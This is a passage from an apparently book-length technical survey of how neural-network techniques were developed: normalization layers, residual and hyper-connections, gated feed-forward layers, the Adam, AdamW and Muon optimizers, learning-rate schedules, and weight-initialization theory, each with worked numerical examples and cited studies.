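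Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so a large step is risky if the slope changes quickly nearby. In their networks, batch normalization reduced how much the gradient changed along the direction of a step, by nearly a factor of 100 early in training. They also proved that, for the same weights, the squared gradient at a layer's output is at most γ²/σ² times its size without normalization, minus two nonnegative terms. With γ = 1 and σ = 3, it is at most a ninth as large.

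That theorem compares two networks at a single point rather than along the path that training follows. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, during training. When each step used the whole dataset, sharpness tended to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hover there. The paper found no evidence that batch normalization made the loss smoother along this path. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposed another explanation, that batch normalization helps by letting training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately.

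Very deep networks needed both batch normalization and skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. Batch normalization can do harm without skip connections. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) proves that it makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in freshly initialized networks that lack them.

### Residual connections

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) started from the puzzling finding that a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The deeper network had a higher error even on its training examples. This ruled out the usual explanation, overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones.

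A deeper network should be able to do at least as well on the training data as a shallower one, because we could copy the shallower network's weights and set each extra layer to pass its input through unchanged. When deeper networks did worse, training had therefore failed to find good weights that existed.

Their remedy was to add each block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

The block now has to learn only the difference F(x) between its input and the desired output. If the desired output is the same as the input, training can push F toward zero, which He and colleagues thought would be easier than training several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The addition requires no extra weights and almost no computation.

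Residual connections allowed deeper networks to reach lower error. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.9% to 28.5%, but lowered the error of networks with residual connections from 27.9% to 25.0%. The researchers then trained a 152-layer network, and a combination of their networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

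"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" arrived at its design using training errors, an argument about what a deeper network could represent, and a few statistics. Gradients in the plain networks had healthy sizes, so vanishing gradients were probably not what made the deeper ones hard to train. Training for three times as long did not help, and the paper left the cause for future work. Later measurements of trained layers found that their outputs were generally smaller in residual networks, as the paper's hypothesis predicted.

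### Later accounts of residual connections

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, expanded the formula. With two blocks, the output is x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)), so information can go through both blocks, either one, or neither. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ such paths. Deleting a single layer from a trained plain network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one block from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks usually made no noticeable difference. Deleting ten blocks left only about a thousandth of the paths, yet the error was only around 20%. They estimated that most of the gradient in this network came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, and concluded that residual networks avoid vanishing gradients through these short paths.

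Littwin and Wolf (2016) qualified this picture in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* by showing that the effective paths grow longer as training goes on. The picture, which was based partly on dissecting trained networks, did lead to a shallower architecture. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a 110-layer residual network with as many weights.

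Plain networks failed even when their gradients had healthy sizes, and short paths do not explain why. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved under simplifying assumptions that the correlation between gradients for different inputs is 1/2ᴸ in an untrained plain network with L layers. At 100 layers it is about 10⁻³⁰, so knowing that an update helps on one example gives almost no indication of whether it helps on a similar one. In a residual network with batch normalization, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, which gives 0.1 at 100 layers. They also devised starting weights that keep gradients correlated, and in preliminary tests used them to train networks of about 200 layers without residual connections.

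De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explained why residual connections and normalization work so well together. In an untrained residual network without normalization, each block adds as much variance as it receives, so the total doubles at every block. With normalization inside the block, each residual branch adds a variance of about 1. By the hundredth block, the incoming signal has a variance of about 100, so the branch contributes about 1% of the total. Most blocks therefore start out passing their input through almost unchanged.

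If this was the important effect, a developer could get it without normalization by multiplying each F by a small number. De and Smith tried this with a trainable multiplier and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three depths. In the table, d is the number of blocks.

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
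| Block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| Multiplier starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing by √2 keeps the variance from growing, but each block still contributes as much as the signal that bypasses it. This method fails at 1,000 layers, so controlling the size of the signal is not enough at that depth.

These results add to the hypothesis of He and colleagues. A block that does almost nothing is a good starting point, as they suspected, but in very deep networks something also has to keep F small. The results do weaken the smoothing account of batch normalization, which holds that its main benefit is to allow larger learning rates. De and Smith found that, with small batches, residual networks did best at similar learning rates with and without normalization. These rates were far below the highest stable rate,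 and the normalized networks were still more accurate. With large batches the higher rates did help, so smoothing may still matter there.

### The transformer and its normalization layers

The transformer combined existing parts. Earlier translation systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM and added attention so that each output word could draw on particular input words. Recurrent networks read one token at a time, which makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A Google team kept attention and dropped recurrence, so that training could process all the positions in a sentence together. They chose among versions mainly by translation quality. The division by √k inside attention came from the same variance rule as the scaling of random starting weights. The gain over recurrent networks grew with scale, which nobody could have measured in the first experiments.

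Transformers use layer normalization, which applies the arithmetic of batch normalization to the numbers in one token's vector, so the result doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. The original transformer normalized after adding each part's output to the residual stream, computing Norm(x + F(x)). Most later models, including GPT-2, compute x + F(Norm(x)), which leaves the residual stream itself unnormalized. De and Smith could not train very deep residual networks for images with normalization on the path that bypasses the blocks, which suggests why the order matters.

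Many models now use RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalization that Zhang and Sennrich proposed in 2019. It divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the vector (2, 4, 6, 8), the root mean square is √30, or about 5.48, so the result is (0.37, 0.73, 1.10, 1.46). According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025), layer normalization and RMSNorm are the most widely used normalization methods. Some developers also normalize the queries and keys inside attention to prevent instability.

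*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) differs in that it began with an examination of trained networks. Zhu and colleagues plotted the inputs to layer normalization against its outputs, and especially in deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve like that of tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. The curve arises because layer normalization divides each vector by its own spread. If two vectors both have a mean of zero, a value of 2 in one with a spread of 1 comes out as 2, and so does a value of 20 in one with a spread of 10. Across many vectors, layer normalization therefore squashes extreme values.

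Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh, γ·tanh(αx) + β, where training sets α, γ and β. It doesn't compute means or variances, and transformers using it matched or outperformed those with normalization. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests that squashing extreme values may be the main benefit of normalization. Plots of summary measurements from inside trained networks led directly to this design, but nobody had to know what any of the plotted numbers represented.

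Others soon improved on Dynamic Tanh. The study of its mathematical relationship to layer normalization derived a similar curve from the layer normalization formula, and this curve handles outliers more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) examined which properties of such functions matter, then searched a large number of candidates. The best was erf(αx + s), a rescaled version of the cumulative bell curve, with α and s both learned in training. It outperformed both kinds of normalization and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. Plots of trained networks had suggested the kind of function to look for, and researchers found a better one by comparing results.

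### Gated feed-forward layers

In most recent models, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer uses three tables of weights instead of two:

z = (f(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂)W₃

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The function f turns the first product into a gate that scales each number in the second product. Noam Shazeer tested several choices of f in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). One of the resulting variants, SwiGLU, had become the most widely used in large language models by 2024.

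Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains and attributed them to "divine benevolence". Other researchers reproduced them anyway. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a gated version lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807 with the same number of weights, while the same function without a gate lowered it only to 1.863. By 2026, six years after Shazeer's paper, developers had been using gates in their largest models for years. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, published that year, still describes the theoretical reasons for the gains as poorly understood and offers an account based on how gates affect optimization.

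### Wider residual streams

The residual connection itself changed little for almost a decade. In 2024 researchers proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update as

new X = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

X holds the parallel streams, one per row. H_pre combines them into one input for the layer, H_post distributes the layer's output among them, and H_res mixes them with each other. The model learns all three during training. An ordinary residual connection has one stream, and each H is 1.

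Hyper-connections improved results for little extra arithmetic, but they removed the guarantee that a signal can pass through the network unchanged. The mixing repeats at every layer, so if each H_res enlarges a signal by 5%, the signal is about 19 times as large after 60 layers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *mHC* (2025) that this caused severe instability and made hyper-connections hard to scale up. It fixed this by requiring that the entries of H_res be at least zero and that every row and column add up to one. Such a matrix can only average the streams. If it keeps 90% of each of two streams and swaps the other 10%, the values 10 and 2 become 9.2 and 2.8, and the total is still 12. Multiplying any number of these matrices gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The code enforces the constraint by repeatedly dividing each row by its sum and then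 each column by its sum.

DeepSeek developed its fix using matrix algebra and observations of failed training runs. Other developers adopted it quickly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses four streams and also rescales H_post to stop extreme values from building up in deep layers. In *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers relaxed the constraint because they thought it limited what the mixing could express. *xHC* (2026) also extends the design. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers trained different streams on different objectives.

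Researchers studied what trained networks do with the extra streams only after the architecture had improved performance. *Ablate and Rescue*, one of the first such studies, points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and so do not carry over directly.

### Good designs from a wrong explanation

Batch normalization is a good design that came partly from a wrong explanation, that it works by reducing covariate shift. Ioffe and Szegedy also had other reasons to expect it to work. They knew that normalizing inputs had worked before, and their gradient calculations were sound. They also counted the training steps each network needed, which would have shown if the method was useless, whatever the theory. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) relied on the same explanation and aimed to reduce covariate shift without calculating statistics from each batch. That goal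 made sense even if the theory was wrong, because dependence on the batch was a real drawback of batch normalization.

A wrong explanation does harm mostly by discouraging people from trying methods that might work. Santurkar and colleagues tested ways of rescaling a layer's values that let their distributions drift more than in a network with no normalization. If batch normalization worked by reducing covariate shift, these methods should have failed, but they worked about as well as batch normalization, and one did better in simplified networks. They therefore called batch normalization's success "somewhat serendipitous" and recommended a more systematic search for normalization methods. A better explanation can make much of that search unnecessary. De and Smith used the variance of signals in an untrained network to calculate how small a multiplier had to be to replace normalization at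 1,000 layers, and adding the multiplier took one line of code.

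## Optimizers and learning-rate schedules

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Developers have replaced plain gradient descent with rules that treat each weight, or each matrix of weights, differently, and they have learned to vary the learning rate during training. Most of these rules came from mathematical ideas, but the accompanying proofs covered simpler problems than training a network, and the proof for the most popular rule was wrong.

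### From gradient descent to Adam

Gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate, so a weight with a slope of 2 moves a thousand times as far as one with a slope of 0.002. A rate high enough to move the second weight usefully could push the first far past its best value.

AdaGrad, a method from 2011, divides each weight's slope by the square root of the sum of all its past squared slopes. That sum can only grow, so the steps keep shrinking, and in neural networks they often become too small too soon. RMSProp avoids this by replacing the sum with a running average that gradually drops old slopes. Geoffrey Hinton presented it in slides for an online course and never published it as a paper. *Swing contract pricing* (2023), a study of energy contracts, cites the slides.

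Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined this scaling with momentum, a running average of the slopes themselves. At step t, Adam computes the following for each weight:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

new weight = old weight − η × m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the current slope, m is the average slope and v is the average squared slope. β₁ and β₂ control how slowly these averages change, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Both averages are too small at first because they start at zero, and m̂ and v̂ are the corrected versions.

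If a weight starts at 0.300 and its first slope is 2, then m = 0.2 and v = 0.004. The corrections turn these into m̂ = 2 and v̂ = 4. The step is 0.001 × 2/√4 = 0.001, so the new weight is 0.299. A slope of 0.002 would have produced the same step. If the next slope is −1, then m̂ = 0.42 and v̂ = 2.50, and the weight falls by another 0.00027. This step is smaller because the two slopes have opposite signs. Without the corrections, the first step would have been about three times as large.

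Kingma and Ba derived the corrections mathematically and showed that a step is rarely larger than η, which makes η easier to choose. They tested the method on handwritten digits, movie reviews and small networks. They also gave a convergence proof, but acknowledged that it did not apply to neural networks because it assumed a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys.

### The flawed proof

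Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret per step goes to zero on convex problems. Regret is the total extra loss that a method suffers compared with the best fixed choice of weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that the proof wrongly assumed that a weight's effective learning rate, η/√v, never rises. It can rise with Adam because v shrinks as large slopes fade from the average.

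Reddi and colleagues gave a counterexample with a single weight x that must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the slope is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the best position is x = −1. Gradient descent moves 3 units left and 2 units right in each cycle, so it reaches x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.87 and the two slopes of −1 by about 1.31 and 1.04. It therefore moves about 1.05 units left and 1.73 units right in each cycle, and ends up at x = 1, the worst position. They proved that similar examples exist for the settings people use in practice.

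AMSGrad, a corrected version of Adam, puts the largest value so far of v, the running average of squared gradients, in the denominator of its update, so the effective learning rate cannot rise. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) identified a mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof and supplied a new proof. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the counterexample for Adam's convergence to every choice of β₁ and β₂ and to several newer optimizers.

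Developers kept using Adam anyway. Heilman and Mohanty observe that it still seems to be more common than AMSGrad, and that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used settings covered by the original counterexample. Part of the reason is that each counterexample is a problem constructed to make Adam fail with settings already chosen, whereas a developer starts with a problem and can tune the settings to it. Other researchers have proved that, in the developer's case, some settings make Adam converge.

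### Weight decay and AdamW

Developers often shrink all weights slightly at each step, which discourages overfitting. One way to do this, L2 regularization, adds λ × weight to the slope, where λ is a small constant. In gradient descent, this is the same as multiplying the weight by 1 − ηλ before the usual step. Most software for Adam also added this term to the slope, but Adam then divides it by √v̂ along with the rest of the slope. If one weight's slopes are typically ten times as large as another's, the term pulls that weight toward zero only about a tenth as strongly.

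Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out the difference and moved the shrinking outside the division:

new weight = old weight − η × m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − η × λ × old weight

Loshchilov and Hutter found a flaw in how Adam handled weight decay by comparing two formulas, then confirmed that fixing it helped. The corrected version, AdamW, did substantially better than Adam on image classification and became the standard optimizer for language models. Its adoption may owe less to efficiency than to other advantages, since Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW in their small transformers.

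### Why Adam does better on language

Adam's advantage over gradient descent is larger for language models than for most other networks. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attributed much of this advantage to rare words. Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on rare words than on common ones, and Adam reduced this difference. They reproduced the effect in image networks and even in linear models by making some categories much rarer than others. The explanation depends on word frequencies, which anyone can count before training starts.

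Rare words are probably an incomplete explanation for Adam's advantage over gradient descent with momentum. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both methods thoroughly and found that gradient descent with momentum performed about as well as Adam when batches were small. Rare words are just as rare with small batches, so rarity alone cannot explain why the gap nearly disappears.

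Gundlach and colleagues used the settings from that study, with batches of 64 sequences, and still needed 1.67 times as much compute with gradient descent as with AdamW. The ratio did not grow noticeably with model size. With batches of more than 128 sequences, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained by gradient descent. Developers of large models need big batches to use thousands of chips efficiently, so Adam's advantage matters to them even if careful tuning can remove it at smaller batch sizes.

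### Warmup and decay

Most training runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Developers then lower it. According to the settings that Heilman and Mohanty collected, Google's BERT had a warmup of 10,000 steps followed by a straight-line decay. Meta's Llama 2 had a warmup of 2,000 steps followed by cosine decay to 10% of the peak, and GPT-3 used the same kind of decay. If s is the fraction of the decay completed, the rate is

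η = peak × [0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos πs)]

This starts at the peak, passes through 55% of it at the halfway point, and levels off near the end.

A cosine schedule requires developers to choose the length of a run in advance. Kaplan and colleagues' misleading allocation rule came partly from using losses measured before schedules had finished. A warmup-stable-decay schedule doesn't require a fixed length, because it holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short cooldown. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, describes a planned schedule of 2,000 warmup steps, 9,000 stable steps and about 1,000 cooldown steps. During the cooldown, the rate is the peak times 1 − √s, where s is the fraction of the cooldown completed, so the rate halves in the first quarter. Developers can start cooldowns from several points in the stable phase of one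 long run to get finished models of different training lengths.

The general mathematical argument for lowering the learning rate during training is old. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the slope of the loss, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep jittering around a good position. For a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss, the jitter adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, where η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore removes about nine tenths of this extra loss. A high rate helps earlier in training, when the weights have far to go.

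Theory was much less useful for choosing the shape of the decay. Classical proofs use step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, and Reddi and colleagues noted that this usually works poorly in practice. Developers tried other curves and kept the ones that gave good losses, although the choice among common schedules matters little. Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency differed by less than 5% among inverse-square-root, linear and cosine decay.

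Adam's formula plausibly explains why warmup helps. At the first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero slope by almost exactly the learning rate η, based on a single batch. A low initial rate limits the damage if that batch is misleading. This reasoning does not determine how long the warmup should be, so developers choose the length by experiment.

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports a close match between convex theory and the behavior of schedules in training large models. The match is surprising because a neural network's loss is not convex. The paper appeared about five years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 with cosine decay.

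### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024, treats a table of weights as a matrix, whereas Adam treats it as a list of unrelated numbers. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. In a typical update matrix, a few singular values are much larger than the rest, and Muon makes them all roughly equal.

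The method keeps a momentum matrix M. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every singular value is 1. Calculating U and V directly is slow, so Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, which requires only matrix multiplication:

1. Add the new gradient matrix G to the old momentum: M = μ × (old M) + G, where μ is a setting slightly below 1.
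2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get X. No singular value of X can exceed 1.
3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times. The constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. Subtract η × X from the weights.

Step 3 changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ but leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The table shows what happens to a matrix whose two singular values are 10 and 1.

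| Iterations completed | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The singular values never settle at exactly 1, but the tenfold difference between them is gone. A large a makes small singular values grow quickly, but it also causes the bouncing.

Muon has a mathematical ancestor in Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 that keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and uses them to rescale the gradient on both sides. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, show that without the averaging, Shampoo's update is

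(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

where U and V now come from G. The two outer factors each divide the singular values by their square roots, so every value becomes 1. Another derivation asks which update lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation, among those whose largest singular value is at most 1. The answer is again UVᵀ.

The optimizer Muon became known through public contests to train small networks as fast as possible. According to *Muon optimizer*, the software's download page, it improved by a factor of 1.35 the speed record for matching the performance of the smallest GPT-2, and cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip.

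The Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted Muon for large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained a 16-billion-weight model on 5.7 trillion tokens. If all the singular values of a matrix with p rows and q columns are 1, its typical entry has a size of 1/√max(p, q), so without the adjustment large matrices would get very small changes. Moonshot rescales the updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, and the widely used machine learning library PyTorch now offers this version.

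Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens using Muon with an added limit on attention logits, and the loss never spiked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among later models trained with Muon. AdamW still updates the embeddings and other weights outside the hidden matrices.

### Twofold savings and fair tuning

Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, and inventors of other optimizers made similar claims. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were badly tuned. Many researchers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million weights, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimizers.

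Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did the full search on small models, then fitted formulas to the results and used them to set the hyperparameters for the largest models. They measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW by calculating how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss.

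No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, were all matrix-based, but their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, AdamW and Muon had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks, 67.2% and 67.0%. Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by automated program search, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW did best with 0.1, so testing either with the other's setting would have been unfair. Rankings also changed during the final decay of the learning rate, so someone comparing optimizers partway through a run could pick the wrong one as best.

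A fit to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with about 20 tokens per weight. In 2026, however, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion weights on one and three trillion tokens, and Muon consistently did better than AdamW. These results do not support treating the prediction as a general limit. The largest models were mixture-of-experts models. Counting only the weights that each token passes through, the runs used roughly 125 or more tokens per weight, compared with 20 in the prediction, and Wen and colleagues had themselves found that the advantage of matrix methods grows with the amount of data. AdamW also deteriorated in NVIDIA's largest batches, of up to 100 million tokens, while Muon did not. But NVIDIA matched the size of the updates across optimizers and did not repeat the exhaustive tuning, so AdamW may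 have had some room to improve.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reported that Muon was 1.55 times as efficient as AdamW, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The two optimizers had nearly identical scaling exponents, which implies that Muon's advantage was roughly constant over the range tested. On this evidence, the safest estimate for ordinary runs is a saving well below half, and it is still unclear how the saving changes with size.

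The same tuning problem affects improvements to Muon. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a new form of weight decay for Muon that appeared to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both versions, the factor fell to 1.03. The remaining improvement in loss was small but real, and it grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte of text as model size increased eightfold.

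Muon can also need fewer tokens than AdamW without saving time, because each step requires extra computation. For a square matrix with d rows, Muon's five Newton–Schulz iterations take about 30d³ operations, while training on a batch of B tokens takes about 6d²B. The ratio is 5d/B, or about 0.5% for 4,096 rows and 4 million tokens, but it becomes large when batches are small. In the small models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the optimizer took more than half of the training time. Muon reached a lower loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when training time was equal. AdamW also lost less performance when its settings were chosen at random. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly found that Muon did better per step in image-generating models with up to 15 billion weights, but AdamW reached intermediate losses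 sooner.

### Mathematics and trial

The main ideas in these optimizers are mathematical, and people could have written down every update rule before training a network, but they could not have derived the settings the same way. Kingma and Ba recommended β₂ = 0.999, which averages squared slopes over roughly the last thousand steps. Developers used that value for BERT but chose 0.95, or about twenty steps, for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. AMSGrad has a better mathematical guarantee than Adam, but few developers adopted it. Developers needed experiments to find out which of the many reasonable derivations were worth using.

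Developers sometimes also used training statistics, without needing to know what the weights represented. Before choosing an optimizer, the Tucano 2 team trained with and without Muon on about 25 billion tokens. The gradient's overall size varied much less with Muon (a volatility of 0.077, against 0.191 without it), and the team adopted it for the full run. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the singular values of momentum matrices in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion weights, and used the trends to choose Newton–Schulz settings for larger models.

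Explanations of Muon's success came after its adoption. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that memorizes facts, some much rarer than others. Gradient descent learns the common facts first, while Muon makes similar progress on all of them. This resembles the rare-word explanation for Adam. The paper also reports supporting evidence from small language models.

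Research on what the resulting networks learn is also recent and does not yet give developers a simple rule. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues for the claim in its title. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found, in models with up to 600 million weights, that the amount of pretraining data can reverse the gap between Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning.

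## Initialization and parametrization derived from theory

Developers find most optimizer settings by experiment, but they can calculate some other parts of a training recipe before training anything, such as how large to make the random starting weights and how to change the learning rate when they make a network wider or deeper. These calculations concern networks whose weights are random or have only just begun to change.

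### The size of the starting weights

A layer of random weights multiplies the variance of its signal by n × Var(W), where n is the number of inputs to each unit and Var(W) is the variance of each weight.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, arrived at this calculation by measuring each layer's outputs and gradients during training. They saw whole layers get stuck on the flat parts of their activation functions, where gradients are close to zero. At the time, researchers usually drew each weight uniformly from the range −1/√n to 1/√n. Such weights have a variance of 1/(3n), so if the units respond roughly linearly, each layer cuts the variance of the signal to a third, and five layers cut it to 1/243.

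Gradients pass through the same weights in the opposite direction. Signals keep their size if n_in × Var(W) = 1, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer, and gradients keep theirs if n_out × Var(W) = 1, where n_out is the number of outputs. Both conditions can hold only if the two numbers are equal, so Glorot and Bengio compromised:

Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

In networks with five hidden layers and the tanh function, the new rule lowered the test error from 27.2% to 15.6% on artificial images of overlapping shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10. Glorot and Bengio warned that the calculation no longer holds once training starts, because the weights then depend on the inputs.

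### Correcting for ReLU

Many later image networks used ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, adapted the derivation to it. They were the same Microsoft team that introduced residual connections later that year. Their argument has four steps:

1. The variance of a unit's sum is n × Var(W) × (mean square of an input).
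2. If the sums in the previous layer are symmetric around zero, ReLU removes half of them and keeps the rest, so the mean square of an input is half the variance of those sums.
3. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by ½ × n × Var(W).
4. This factor equals 1 when Var(W) = 2/n.

For a layer with 512 inputs, the weights should have a standard deviation of √(2/512), or 0.0625.

If a developer leaves out the factor of one half and sets Var(W) to 1/n, the variance halves at every layer. After 22 layers, a typical signal is 1/2,048 of its original size. After 30 layers, the variance is 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth, of its original value, and a typical signal is 1/32,768 of its original size. Gradients shrink by the same factor on the way back, so the early layers barely learn.

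The experiments agreed with this arithmetic. A 22-layer network could be trained with either rule, though it began improving sooner with the new one. A 30-layer network trained with the new rule but stalled completely with Glorot and Bengio's. The derivation also explained why another team had earlier been unable to train its deeper networks directly after initializing all weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. In one of those networks, the gradient would have reached the second layer about 17,000 times too small.

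Good initialization made the 30-layer network trainable, but its error on ImageNet was 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer network. At 14 layers, the two initialization rules gave almost the same accuracy. Deeper networks still did worse than shallower ones until the team added residual connections.

### How far a signal can travel

A network can keep its signals at the right size and still lose the information in them, for example by turning every image into nearly the same vector. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues studied this with mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many random quantities with their averages. They could predict how the lengths of two input vectors and the correlation between them would change from layer to layer in a very wide network with random weights. With tanh,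 the lengths settled within about 4 layers and the correlation within about 20.

Nearby inputs grow more alike or less alike depending on

χ = n × Var(W) × (average squared slope of the activation function)

Two similar inputs merge as they pass through the layers if χ is below 1 and drift apart if it is above 1. ReLU has a slope of 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ is ½ × n × Var(W), and setting it to 1 gives He and colleagues' rule again.

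Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the variance of the gradient also changes by a factor of χ at each layer, so gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1. Below 1, the differences between inputs fade over a typical depth of

ξ = −1/ln χ

which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 layers for χ = 0.99. They predicted that a network would train only if its depth was not much greater than ξ. In tests with 10 to 300 layers, networks trained up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers for χ = 0.9. The pattern was the same for two datasets and two optimizers. The multiple of six came from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it.

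They also predicted from their equations that any amount of dropout limits how far signals can travel, whatever the starting weights. Dropout randomly switches off some units during training to reduce overfitting. In the experiments, switching off as few as 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### Ten thousand layers

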